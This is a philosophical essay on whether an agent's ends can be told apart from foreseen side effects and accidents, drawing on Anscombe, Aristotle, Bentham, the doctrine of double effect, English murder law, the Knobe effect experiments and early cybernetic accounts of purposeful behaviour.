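# Teleology and Intention: Can an Agent's Ends Be Identified from Its Behaviour and Its Effects?

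## What it means to act for an end

Teleology is the study of ends, meaning what things are for and what agents do things for. An action always has many effects, and the agent usually acts for only a few of them. Someone who puts a coin into a coffee machine gets a cup of coffee, has one less coin, and uses some water and electricity. Compagno (2024) points out in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* that it would be a mistake to count all of these effects as reasons for putting in the coin. Philosophers of action want to know what distinguishes the coffee from the other effects, and whether anyone other than the agent can tell which effects were intended.

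Much of the modern discussion goes back to an example in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source with a slow poison that nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. The house is occupied by party chiefs and their families, who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner thinks that if they die, better men will probably take over, and he has told the man at the pump all of this. The passage, reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, also describes other things that happen as the man pumps. His arm goes up and down, and his muscles contract. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one position the shadow looks like a face peering out. The pump clicks in a rhythm.

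Which of these things is he pumping for? And how could somebody watching from the garden know?

*A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) summarises Anscombe's view that most people can say straight off what another person is doing, and that what they say will usually be something the person intends. Someone watching the man in the garden will probably be right to say "he is pumping water". It is harder to tell whether he also intends to poison the chiefs. He may know nothing about the poison. He may know and not care, a case Anscombe also considers, in which he says he was only doing his job. Or he may want the chiefs dead. His arm moves in the same way and the same people die in all three cases, so even a complete list of the effects of pumping would not show which of them he is after.

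### Aristotle's final cause

The oldest vocabulary for this problem comes from Aristotle, who held in the *Physics* that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped why it is so, and that "why?" has four kinds of answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates them with a bronze statue. The material cause is the bronze. The formal cause is what the thing is, here the shape of the bronze. The efficient cause is where the change comes from, which Aristotle identifies as the art of bronze-casting rather than the individual sculptor who has mastered it. The final cause is that for the sake of which something exists or someone acts. The sculptor makes a model, prepares a mould and pours the metal for the sake of the statue. Everyday actions have final causes too. If someone asks why a man is walking about, "to be healthy" is a good answer,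 and Aristotle counts health as a cause of the walking. This sounds odd because the English word "cause" suggests a push, while a final cause is closer to a reason why.

Aristotle thinks there can be an end that nobody has thought about. Spiders make webs and swallows make nests, he says, "neither by art nor after inquiry or deliberation", and plants send their roots down for the sake of nourishment. To the objection that nature can't be compared to craft because craftsmen deliberate and nature does not, he answers that "art does not deliberate" either. Coope (2021), in *Aristotle on Nature, Deliberation, and Purposiveness*, calls this puzzling, since some craftsmen do need to deliberate. It is less puzzling if "art" means the body of knowledge rather than the person using it. The steps of casting a statue are for the sake of the statue, whatever a particular sculptor believes or wants.

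Aristotle's argument that natural things have ends is weaker than his account of what an end is. He argues that front teeth regularly come up sharp and molars broad, that coincidences are not regular, and that teeth therefore grow as they do for an end. This works only if coincidence and ends are the only possible explanations. Aristotle himself describes a third explanation, that creatures whose parts happened to suit them survived while the others perished, but rejects it because it does not explain the regularity. Natural selection, which adds inheritance, does explain it. The example of the man at the pump does not depend on whether Aristotle was right about teeth.

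A teleological attribution, such as "he walks in order to be healthy", is a statement that someone did something, or that something happens, in order to bring about a certain result. The health comes after the walk, but Huoranszki (2023) argues in *Intentional Actions and Final Causes* that explaining the walk this way does not make the health a backward cause of it. A backward cause would have to exist, whereas the end of an action may never come about. Aristotle said that a man who walks to move his bowels, and gets no result, has walked "in vain". Similarly, suppose the man at the pump is sending poisoned water to the house to kill the party chiefs, but they leave an hour before it reaches the taps. He still pumped in order to kill them, although there are no later deaths that could have caused his pumping.

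So whatever makes the attribution true must lie somewhere else. It might lie in the agent, in the process he is taking part in, or in what he would have done had things been different. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) builds a formal version of the last idea, in which an act depends on how things would have gone without it and no influence runs from the future to the past.

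The possibility of failure is also a useful sign that an end is present. The man who pumps for an empty house has failed, whereas a boulder that rolls down a slope and misses a tree has not "failed" to hit it (the boulder example is from Compagno (2024), *A Counterfactual View of Intention*).

### Functions, goals and intentions

The phrase "for the sake of" can refer to at least three things that are easily confused. One is function, which is what a part or trait is for. The function of a heart, for example, is to pump blood. A function need not be anyone's intention, and a heart that has stopped beating still has that function.

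A goal is a feature of behaviour. In *The Four Causes*, Hennig (2009) describes a beaver that keeps adjusting what the wood does until there is a dam, rather than starting a process that then runs by itself. This is goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour organised towards a result, whether or not the beaver has a mental picture of a dam.

The man at the pump has an intention when he knows about the poison and pumps to kill the chiefs. He aims at their deaths and believes that pumping is a means to them. His equipment may have a different function. The pump is for supplying the house with water, even while he uses it for murder.

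Not all authors distinguish the terms in this way. Huoranszki calls the behaviour of spiders and bees intentional because they act for ends, and finds it incredible that they must first represent those ends to themselves. Others reserve "intentional" for creatures that have intentions. The disagreement is partly about a word, but also about whether an agent must represent an end in order to have one. Huoranszki also drops Aristotle's condition that the last stage of a process is its end only if it is also the best. Under that condition, death is not the end for the sake of which a man was born. On Huoranszki's account, a man who has lost his bearings and walks north to reach a place in the south is still acting for an end, though badly.

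One can also describe behaviour as directed at an end without explaining it by that end. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, traces this distinction through biology, where Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" in 1958 so that his colleagues could recognise end-directed systems without committing to any theory of what causes them. Two people can agree that the beaver's movements are directed at building a dam but disagree about why beavers behave that way.

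### Intention, and actions under a description

Anscombe opened her book by separating three uses of "intention". A man expresses an intention for the future when he says at breakfast that he is going to pump water that afternoon. His pumping is an intentional action, since he does it on purpose and not because of a spasm in his arm. The intention with which he pumps is to poison the people in the house. These uses are related, unlike the meanings of "bank", and Anscombe wanted an account that would show how.

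They can still occur separately. A person may intend to review a book and never open it, or may fidget with a pen intentionally but for no further purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers are mainly divided over whether to explain intentional action by a mental state of intending. The orthodox view does so, while philosophers inspired by Anscombe prefer to do without such a state. The watcher in the garden mostly wants to know the intention with which the man acts.

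For Anscombe, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, where the question is a request for a reason for acting. Requests for a cause, such as "Why did the lights go out?", or for evidence, such as "Why do you think they are serving chips?", do not count. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully reply, "I was not aware I was doing that."

That reply may be true of an action under one description and false of the same action under another. In Anscombe's example, a man is sawing a plank, sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making a great deal of sawdust. He may know that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is Smith's. His single action is then intentional under the description "sawing a plank" and not intentional under the description "sawing Smith's plank". The question of whether an action was intentional is therefore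 incomplete unless it specifies a description. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally.

Repeating "Why?" puts some of the descriptions into an order. Why is the man moving his arm up and down? He is pumping. Why is he pumping? To fill the house's water supply. Why do that? To poison the people inside. Each answer gives a wider description of the same action, and the last gives the intention with which he does everything before it. The shadow on the rockery has no place in the series. Neither do the clicks, even if he has noticed them, because he would not offer them as an answer to any of the questions. (He could be clicking out a signal to somebody, of course. Then they would have a place, and the watcher would have missed it.)

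Asking agents why they act is a limited way to find out about their ends. A person can lie, as Anscombe observed. She held that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves, but an onlooker does have to observe them. Sincere answers can also be wrong, and Speaks raises the case of self-deception, in which a person has false beliefs about why he is acting. The method also cannot be used with beavers, since they cannot answer questions.

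### Two kinds of underdetermination

Evidence underdetermines an answer when it fits more than one. For claims about ends this can happen in two very different ways.

An agent's end is epistemically underdetermined when there is a fact about what it is, but the available evidence fits several answers. Bierson and Schwenkler's *What Is the Bearing of Thinking on Doing?* gives the example of seeing someone through a window furtively taking letters from a neighbour's mailbox. The person may be stealing the letters, or collecting them as a favour while the neighbour is on holiday. What is visible from the window fits both explanations, but learning what the neighbour had asked for might well settle the question.

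In semantic underdetermination, there is no single correct answer, so even complete evidence would leave several attributions equally right. For example, counting every hair on a man's head may not settle whether he is bald.

It may likewise be unclear whether the man at the pump wants the chiefs dead for its own sake or only as a means of removing them from power. If he would stop pumping on hearing that they had all resigned, he seems to want only their removal, whereas if he would carry on regardless, he seems to want their deaths for their own sake. But suppose he has never thought about it, and whether he would stop depends on how the messenger worded the news. Someone could know all of this about him and still have no ground for preferring one attribution to the other.

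The underdetermination is epistemic if complete knowledge of the physics, the history and what the agent would do in other circumstances would settle what the agent's ends are, and semantic if it would not.

Complete knowledge here covers much more than behaviour, including what is going on inside the agent's head. Behaviour alone might therefore never settle what the agent's end is, even if there is a fact about it. Speaks makes a related point against one reading of Anscombe: physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but it does not follow that electrons depend on blips. The record must also leave out sentences such as "he did it in order to kill them", or the test becomes trivial. The test also assumes that facts about ends depend on the physics, the history and the agent's dispositions taken together. A philosopher who thinks intentions are something over and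 above all three will say that a negative result shows only that the record left something out.

The example of the man at the pump raises three questions. What distinguishes the effects he intends from the clicks, the shadow and the other effects of his pumping? Is an end a relation between behaviour and its results, a state inside the agent, or the attribution that best predicts what the agent will do? And can an observer identify an agent's end? The answer to the third question depends on the answer to the second. If an end is a state inside the agent, there may be a fact about what it is that the observer's evidence cannot settle. But if an end is whatever attribution predicts best, two attributions that predict equally well are equally correct, so no further evidence is needed to choose between them.

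## Intended effects, foreseen side effects and accidents

An intended effect is one the agent aims to bring about, as an end or as a means. A foreseen side effect is one the agent expects but does not aim to bring about. An accident is an effect the agent neither intended nor foresaw. If the man at the pump wants the party chiefs dead, he intends their deaths, and he also intends the poisoned water to reach their taps as a means of killing them. The clicking of the pump is a foreseen side effect once he has noticed it. If the water also kills a dog that drinks from a leak he knew nothing about, the dog's death is an accident.

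### Direct and oblique intention

Jeremy Bentham drew almost the same distinctions in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He calls a consequence directly intentional when the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional when the person foresaw it as likely, but the prospect of it was not one of those causes. Bentham also divides direct intention in two. A consequence is ultimately intentional if the prospect of it would have been enough on its own to make the person act, and mediately intentional if the prospect moved him only because the consequence would lead to something else.

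His example is the death of William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, or saw no danger of it, the killing was unintentional. If he aimed at a stag, saw that he was as likely to kill the king, and shot anyway, it was obliquely intentional. If he shot the king out of hatred, for the pleasure of destroying him, the death was ultimately intentional. If he did it to rob the body, the death was mediately intentional.

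Some effects do not fit the three classes neatly. An agent may think an effect possible but unlikely and act anyway. The effect is not quite a foreseen side effect, because he did not expect it, but it is hardly an accident either, because he had thought of it. Lawyers call acting in this way recklessness, and it matters a good deal in the law of murder.

An intended effect can also come about by accident. Bentham imagines a man who runs at another to knock him down. Someone steps between them, the runner cannot stop, and he knocks his victim over by crashing into the person in the way. The fall is still an intended effect because he ran in order to cause it, although he had not planned to cause it that way. An intended effect also does not have to be likely. A poisoner who thinks his poison has a one in ten chance of working still pumps in order to kill.

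### Double effect

Moral theologians use the distinction in the doctrine of double effect. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker provided he intends to save his own life, does not intend the killing, and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 has four conditions:

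- The action itself is good or at least indifferent.
- The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
- There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

An observer who knows what causes what can check whether a bad effect was in fact the means to a good one, but it is harder to check what the agent intended. A surgeon who removes a cancerous womb from a pregnant woman does not need the fetus to die in order to save her, but he might still want it to die for other reasons.

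Under the doctrine of double effect, people can still be to blame for harm they merely foresee. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, describes merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous, and unemployed gravediggers who sell the same oil to create orders for graves. The gravediggers directly intend the deaths, while the merchants only foresee them. Both are murderers, and a supporter of double effect can hold that the merchants are no better. So we cannot infer what people intended from how bad they are.

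### The two bombers

The standard test case compares two bomber pilots. In Michael Bratman's version (1987), which Di Nucci quotes in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, both want to weaken the enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, kill the children and terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next to it and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a lot and decided that destroying the plant is worth it. Both pilots expect to kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends to. According to a longer extract in The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman was mainly interested in the psychology behind this common-sense verdict rather than the moral principle.

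Bratman gives three marks of an intended effect. First, the agent looks for ways to achieve it, so Terror Bomber has to work out what time of day to attack and which bombs to use on a school. Second, the agent rules out plans that conflict with it. If moving some troops would lead the enemy to evacuate the children, Terror Bomber has a reason to leave the troops where they are. Third, the agent adjusts when the effect might not happen. If Terror Bomber learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he will try to follow them. Strategic Bomber does none of this to bring about the children's deaths. He is free to move the troops, and he will not follow the children to the new school.

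Pursuit is the easiest of the three to observe. A plane that changes course each time the children change schools is good evidence, though not proof, that the pilot intends to hit them, since a pilot who believed the enemy was moving its munitions along with the children would fly the same way. Refusing a conflicting plan is visible only as inaction, such as leaving troops where they are, which can have many reasons. The search for means is mostly mental, but it can leave traces, such as a request for the school's timetable. If the raid goes to plan and no records are kept, an observer might see none of the three.

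Gladness at an effect, and effort to stay on a course that leads to it, are less reliable signs of intention than they seem. Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences* (1980), points out that both pilots will be glad to hear that many civilians have died. Terror Bomber needs the deaths. Strategic Bomber (Bennett calls him the tactical bomber) is glad because a low death toll would mean that his bombs had failed to explode or had landed in a field. He will also use all his skill to stay on a course that leads to the deaths, dodging the defences and repairing his bomb-aiming equipment. The two pilots' efforts differ only when causing the deaths requires different actions from achieving Strategic Bomber's goal.

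An observer could also infer too much from the comparison. Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber might have bombed a school if that had been his only option. That would reveal something about his character, but it would not show that he intended to kill the children on this raid. Di Nucci asks where the difference in intention comes from if both pilots want the same thing and both believe that either killing the children or destroying the munitions would achieve it. Bratman would answer that having a plan is a mental state distinct from believing and wanting. If he is right, even someone who knew everything the pilots believed and wanted might not know which pilot had which plan.

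### The closeness problem

Bennett separates the pilots by asking whether each would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on which other beliefs change too. If the pilots change only that one belief, both will still fly, because Terror Bomber still believes that the raid will lower morale. If they also change every belief connected with it, neither will fly, because Strategic Bomber will reason that a raid that kills nobody must have missed the factory. Bennett therefore has them change only their beliefs about the deaths and about what the deaths would cause. Terror Bomber then expects no fall in morale and stays at home, while Strategic Bomber flies. Formal tests that block an effect use the same idea.

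But the test also implies that some people did not intend to kill when almost everyone would say they did. Foot had already described two such cases. In one, a surgeon crushes the skull of an unborn child to save a woman in labour, and might say that he only needed to make the head smaller. In the other, rising water traps a party of potholers behind a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave. They blow him up with dynamite and explain that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought such excuses ridiculous, but admitted that it is hard to say what is wrong with them.

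Bennett showed that the same excuse is open to Terror Bomber. The argument runs as follows:

1. An agent intends an effect only if his expectation of it helps to explain why he acts.
2. Terror Bomber acts in order to lower morale, and for this it is enough that people believe the civilians are dead until the war is over.
3. To produce that belief, the civilians' bodies need only be "inoperative" for that long.
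4. Being dead means being inoperative for that long and for ever afterwards, and nobody intends a combination of two things without intending both.
5. Being inoperative for ever afterwards does nothing for Terror Bomber's purpose.
6. So he does not intend the civilians to die, although he is certain that they will.

Bennett supports the fourth premise, which may look like a trick, with an ordinary example from politics. A politician sets out to break up a trade union for a month so that it cannot call a strike in December. He knows the union will never recover, but he does not care whether it does. He seems to intend the month's disruption and merely foresee the union's permanent end. Anyone who accepts this needs a reason to treat the bomber differently.

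The obvious reply is that the bomber also intends the deaths, because they are so close to what he intends. Foot asked what the criterion of closeness would be. Certainty that the deaths will follow cannot be the criterion, because they are just as certain to follow from Strategic Bomber's raid, so he would intend them too. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) tries to defend double effect against the objection but still describes a criterion as extremely difficult to specify.

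Charles Fried argued instead that crushing a man or blowing him to atoms just is harming him. But when Oedipus struck the man on the road, that same act was striking his father, which he did not intend. Even if crushing the skull and killing the child are one action, the surgeon may intend it only under the description "crushing the skull".

Gilbert Harman suggested that the test draws distinctions that agents themselves may not draw. If the bomber has never distinguished being dead from being out of action until the war is over, it is wrong to say that he intends one and not the other. This is plausible, but it applies only to bombers who have not considered the distinction. Once someone puts Bennett's question to the bomber, he has drawn it, and the argument succeeds. Bennett also considers refusing to divide up irreversible changes in this way. The deaths would then count as intended,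 but so would the end of the union.

Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, first gives a simpler answer, that the bomber intends the civilians' deaths as a means because he has chosen to make them seem dead by killing them. Pruss then describes a case this answer does not cover. A rich eccentric promises to save a million lives through famine relief if a man will enter his zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees. The first mammal is the zookeeper. The man knows this, but shoots him because he is a mammal, not because he is human. Pruss concludes that we should judge actions by what the agent accomplishes. The man planned a mammal's death, and since that death was also a human being's, he accomplished the death of a human being. This may save the moral principle, but only by granting that he did not intend to kill a human being.

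Warren Quinn's proposal has the same limitation. Quinn asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something so that their involvement furthers his purpose. Terror Bomber does, whether he needs the civilians dead or only apparently dead. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his friends also meets this description, and that defenders of double effect had wanted to call his death a side effect. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys the forms of the objection and argues that the strongest, a dilemma, is still unsolved.

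One can also accept the conclusion. According to *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994), followers of Aquinas already hold that someone whose only defence against an attacker is a flame-thrower at close range can fire it intending only to incapacitate the attacker. This is less absurd than it sounds if the aim is to identify ends rather than to judge people. Suppose someone had offered Terror Bomber a gas that would put the civilians to sleep and convince everybody that they were dead. If he would have been just as happy to use it, then in a clear sense he did not need them to die. That would be a fact about him, though an ordinary raid would never reveal it. If he has no settled inclination either way, his end may be semantically underdetermined.

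### Virtual certainty in English law

Juries have to decide what a defendant intended even though philosophers disagree about closeness. The leading English case on murder is the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the child died. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, and the prosecution accepted that Woollin had wanted neither. The trial judge told the jury that they could find the intention if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him. The House of Lords held that this direction blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and it replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

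The judge should have used a direction from an earlier case, *Nedrick* (1986), which the Lords kept with a small change. In the wording E-Law Resources gives, jurors "are not entitled to find the necessary intention" unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

Some of what Bentham called oblique intention can therefore be enough for murder. Tyrrel's shot at the stag would not qualify, because he thought the king's death no more likely than the stag's. In the leading speech, Lord Steyn discussed a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team. That killing might not qualify either, because the terrorist may not have foreseen the death as virtually certain. But the man at the pump who knows about the poison and says he was only doing his job could be guilty of murder,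 and so could Strategic Bomber, if we ignore the law of war.

Lawyers disagree about whether foresight of this kind is intention or only evidence of it. In *Woollin*, Lord Steyn wrote that under the *Nedrick* direction "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". The direction itself is weaker, since it specifies when jurors may not find intention but never requires them to find it. A commentary on the case argues that the House of Lords had earlier decided, in *Moloney* (1985), that foresight was only evidence of intention, except when the defendant foresaw the result as morally certain. In *Woollin*, the Lords replaced "infer" with "find" in the direction. People infer an intention from evidence, so the new word perhaps favours treating foresight as intention, though Lord Steyn said only that it was clearer.

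The question returned to the Court of Appeal in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), after a group of youths threw a young man off a bridge into a wide river. He had told them he could not swim, according to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors. The court held that *Woollin* had not made foresight of virtual certainty part of the definition of intention. But it saw little practical difference between the two views and upheld the convictions.

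On the evidence view, evidence of an intention has to be evidence of something further, presumably that the defendant acted in order to kill or injure. This is difficult to reconcile with *Woollin*, where the prosecution had conceded that the defendant did not want to do either. The LCCSA's note on a 2004 appeal describes the direction as a way to fill a gap in the prosecution's case when the defendant acted without such a purpose. That makes the direction sound more like a substitute for an intended effect than a way of detecting one. Lord Steyn said that "intent" need not have the same meaning throughout the criminal law, so *Woollin* is a poor guide to what people act for.

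### The Knobe effect

Ordinary speakers may also stretch the word. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, randomly assigned 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two short stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits. In one story it will also harm the environment, and in the other it will also help the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the effect on the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and has the predicted effect.

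Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the help, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. A second experiment with 42 people replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When his order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, only 30% said he had done so intentionally. Participants also rated how much blame or praise the agent deserved on a scale from 0 to 6. Blame for the harm averaged 4.8 and praise for the help averaged 1.4. People who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional.

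The result has replicated well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts from 2018, both successful. One of them, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), found a gap of 1.75 standard deviations between the two groups, compared with 1.45 in the original. However, Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect* gave 16 scenarios to 416 Iranian university students and did not find the effect. There were only 26 students per scenario, but that should have been enough to detect a gap as large as Knobe's. Perhaps the effect depends more on the story, the translation or the population than the successful replications suggest.

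The most direct explanation of these answers is that people mean what they say, and that the ordinary concept of doing something intentionally is partly evaluative. A rival explanation is that people who blame the chairman avoid saying "he didn't do it intentionally" because it sounds like an excuse. If so, the effect should disappear once they have another way to condemn him. This seemed to happen in Lindauer and Southwood (2021), where participants tended to agree that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally but did so knowingly, and was responsible and to blame.

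Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that people were agreeing with the second half of that long sentence and tolerating the first. They asked 67 people to rank four statements that paired intentional or unintentional harm with blame or no blame. About 52% ranked first the statement that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, while 21% preferred the statement that he was to blame but did not do so intentionally. In a second study, with 250 people, ratings were nearly the same whether participants saw one statement or all four, whereas the excuse theory predicts a difference. This counts against that theory, but the preference for "intentionally" in the second study was small and fell just short of statistical significance.

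Alternatively, "intentionally" may be a descriptive concept that people misapply when they disapprove of someone. Or they may be comparing the chairman's attitude with the one they think he ought to have, much as coffee counts as cold at a temperature that would be warm for beer. Dean Pettit and Knobe (2009) proposed an account of this second kind. People expect the chairman to be at least somewhat against harming the environment, so by comparison his indifference counts as favouring the harm. The same indifference falls short of what they would expect from someone in favour of helping.

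The two chairmen make the same decision, for the same reason and with the same indifference. If the ordinary concept of intentional action is partly evaluative, a full record of their behaviour, beliefs and desires would not settle whether each acted intentionally, because someone would still have to judge whether the effect was good or bad. Two observers with the same full record but different values could therefore give different answers.

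But Knobe asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, not whether he started the programme in order to harm it. An agent can do something intentionally without acting in order to do it. Bratman says that Strategic Bomber does not intend to kill the children, but Bratman does not deny that the bomber kills them intentionally. The chairman says that all he wants is profit, and if the programme had been harmless he would presumably not have looked for another way to damage the environment. In both of Knobe's stories the effect on the environment is a foreseen side effect. The experiment may show that "intentionally" is an evaluative word, but it does not show that values help determine which effects an agent acts to bring about.

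There is reason to distrust quick verdicts about intention in hard cases, because they may partly reflect moral judgments about the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone diverts a runaway trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a track where it kills a workman. Some people will want to say that he intended the workman's death, but would not say so if he had diverted the trolley to save five lives, even though the death plays the same causal role in both plans. People's conviction that Terror Bomber must have intended the civilians' deaths, whatever Bennett's argument shows, may likewise come partly from their belief that he should not have bombed them.

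## Ends as a relation between behaviour and its results

Someone watching a beaver can see that it keeps adjusting the wood until there is a dam, without knowing anything about what goes on inside the animal. In the mid-twentieth century, some scientists and philosophers argued that having an end consists in behaving this way, and that the behaviour is not merely evidence of the end. If so, the same account should cover beavers, people and guided missiles, without anyone first having to settle which of them have minds. Ends would also be observable, since someone who had seen enough of the behaviour would have seen everything relevant.

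### Feedback and the torpedo

The best-known early statement of the view is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). It proposes to study objects only through what goes into them and what comes out, leaving aside how they work inside. It counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event, as when a torpedo hits a ship.

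They arrive at the torpedo by repeatedly dividing behaviour into kinds. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if it does not, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. They call purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if it uses feedback from the goal while it is going on. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

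The feedback here is negative, meaning that the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next in a way that tends to close that gap. A target-seeking torpedo picks up a signal from the ship and steers to reduce the error in its course. If the ship turns, the error grows and the torpedo turns too. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it once it has begun.

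Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that corrects too strongly will overshoot, receive a stronger signal in the opposite direction, overshoot again by more, and miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed something very similar in patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. As well as classifying behaviour, they used the theory to suggest that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

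Not every machine has a purpose in this sense. People design clocks for a purpose, and clocks run in an orderly way, but they do not move towards a final condition. People can use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random, and reaching a target is no part of how the gun itself works. The purposes of designers and users therefore do not determine what a machine's own goal is.

The weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted", because almost anything may be interpreted as directed at something. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that the definition is vague, and they defend the concept by pointing to voluntary action. A person who lifts a glass selects a purpose rather than a set of muscle contractions, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call this purpose a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. That may well be true, but it is an odd thing for them to rely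 on, since it is a fact about what goes on inside the person.

### The exchange with Richard Taylor

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected that the definitions were far too broad. Under them, a perfectly still object "behaves" when other things move around it, because it changes relative to its surroundings. Taylor also complained that the word "correlation" had no definition. In its ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. Any process that stops leaves its object in some relation to other things, so any stopping point could count as a goal. For example, a pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind swings less and less until it hangs straight down again, and that position could count as its goal.

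Rosenblueth and Wiener, two of the original three, replied in the same year with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. They remarked that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in their earlier paper. Their best argument was an example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. A car is following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether the driver is a human being or a system of mechanical sensors and controls. They also observed that a weapon might be organised so that it killed innocent people, contrary to its designer's intention, in which case its goal would not be the designer's.

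Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, notes that they revised the classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. In doing so they conceded a point, or perhaps accepted an unwelcome consequence. It is hard to see why anyone who allows that a compass needle has a purpose should deny one to the pendulum.

Taylor accepted the complaint that he had never said what he took purpose to be, and in his rejoinder he explained it in terms of belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had not thought about the chair. He also raised an objection that has lasted better than his points about wording. A machine's behaviour has many results, and he doubted that anyone could pick out one of them as the goal without implicitly relying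 on human purposes.

Error correction partly answers this. The pursuing car uses fuel, wears down its tyres and gets closer to the man, but it corrects only its distance from the man. If he turns left, the car turns left, but it makes no adjustment to keep its tyres wearing at the same rate. Error correction therefore rules out many of the results as ends, but not all of them, because the car that keeps getting closer to the man also keeps getting closer to his coat.

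### Plasticity, persistence and independence

Later writers tried to specify more exactly what kind of pattern was needed. In *Teleology*, Tugby describes the version that Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed in the 1950s and 1960s, which is based on plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic with respect to a result if it can reach that result by different routes or from different starting conditions. It is persistent if it adjusts to disturbances in a way that keeps it on course for the result. Nagel wanted to define both without words such as "goal" or "purpose", so that talk of ends could in principle be replaced by talk of mechanisms.

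He described a system by the values of its parts. Suppose the system is in a state G. A primary variation is a change in one value that would take the system out of G if the other values stayed the same. The system is "directively organised" towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other values change in a way that keeps the system in G or returns it to G. One can add changes in the environment as a further variable.

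Nagel's own standard example is the water in human blood, which makes up about 90% of it. Let A be the rate at which water enters the blood and B the rate at which the kidneys remove it. The conditions then apply as follows:

- Someone drinks a litre of water, so A rises. If B did not change, the blood would become too dilute, so this is a primary variation.
- The kidneys pass more urine. B rises, and the blood returns to about 90% water, which is persistence.
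- After a run on a hot day the blood has too little water. The kidneys hold water back, and the runner becomes thirsty and drinks. The blood reaches the same state from the opposite side and partly by another route, which is plasticity.
- Someone who drinks many litres in an hour can overwhelm the kidneys. The system compensates only within a range, and Nagel accepted that systems are more or less directively organised depending on how wide that range is.

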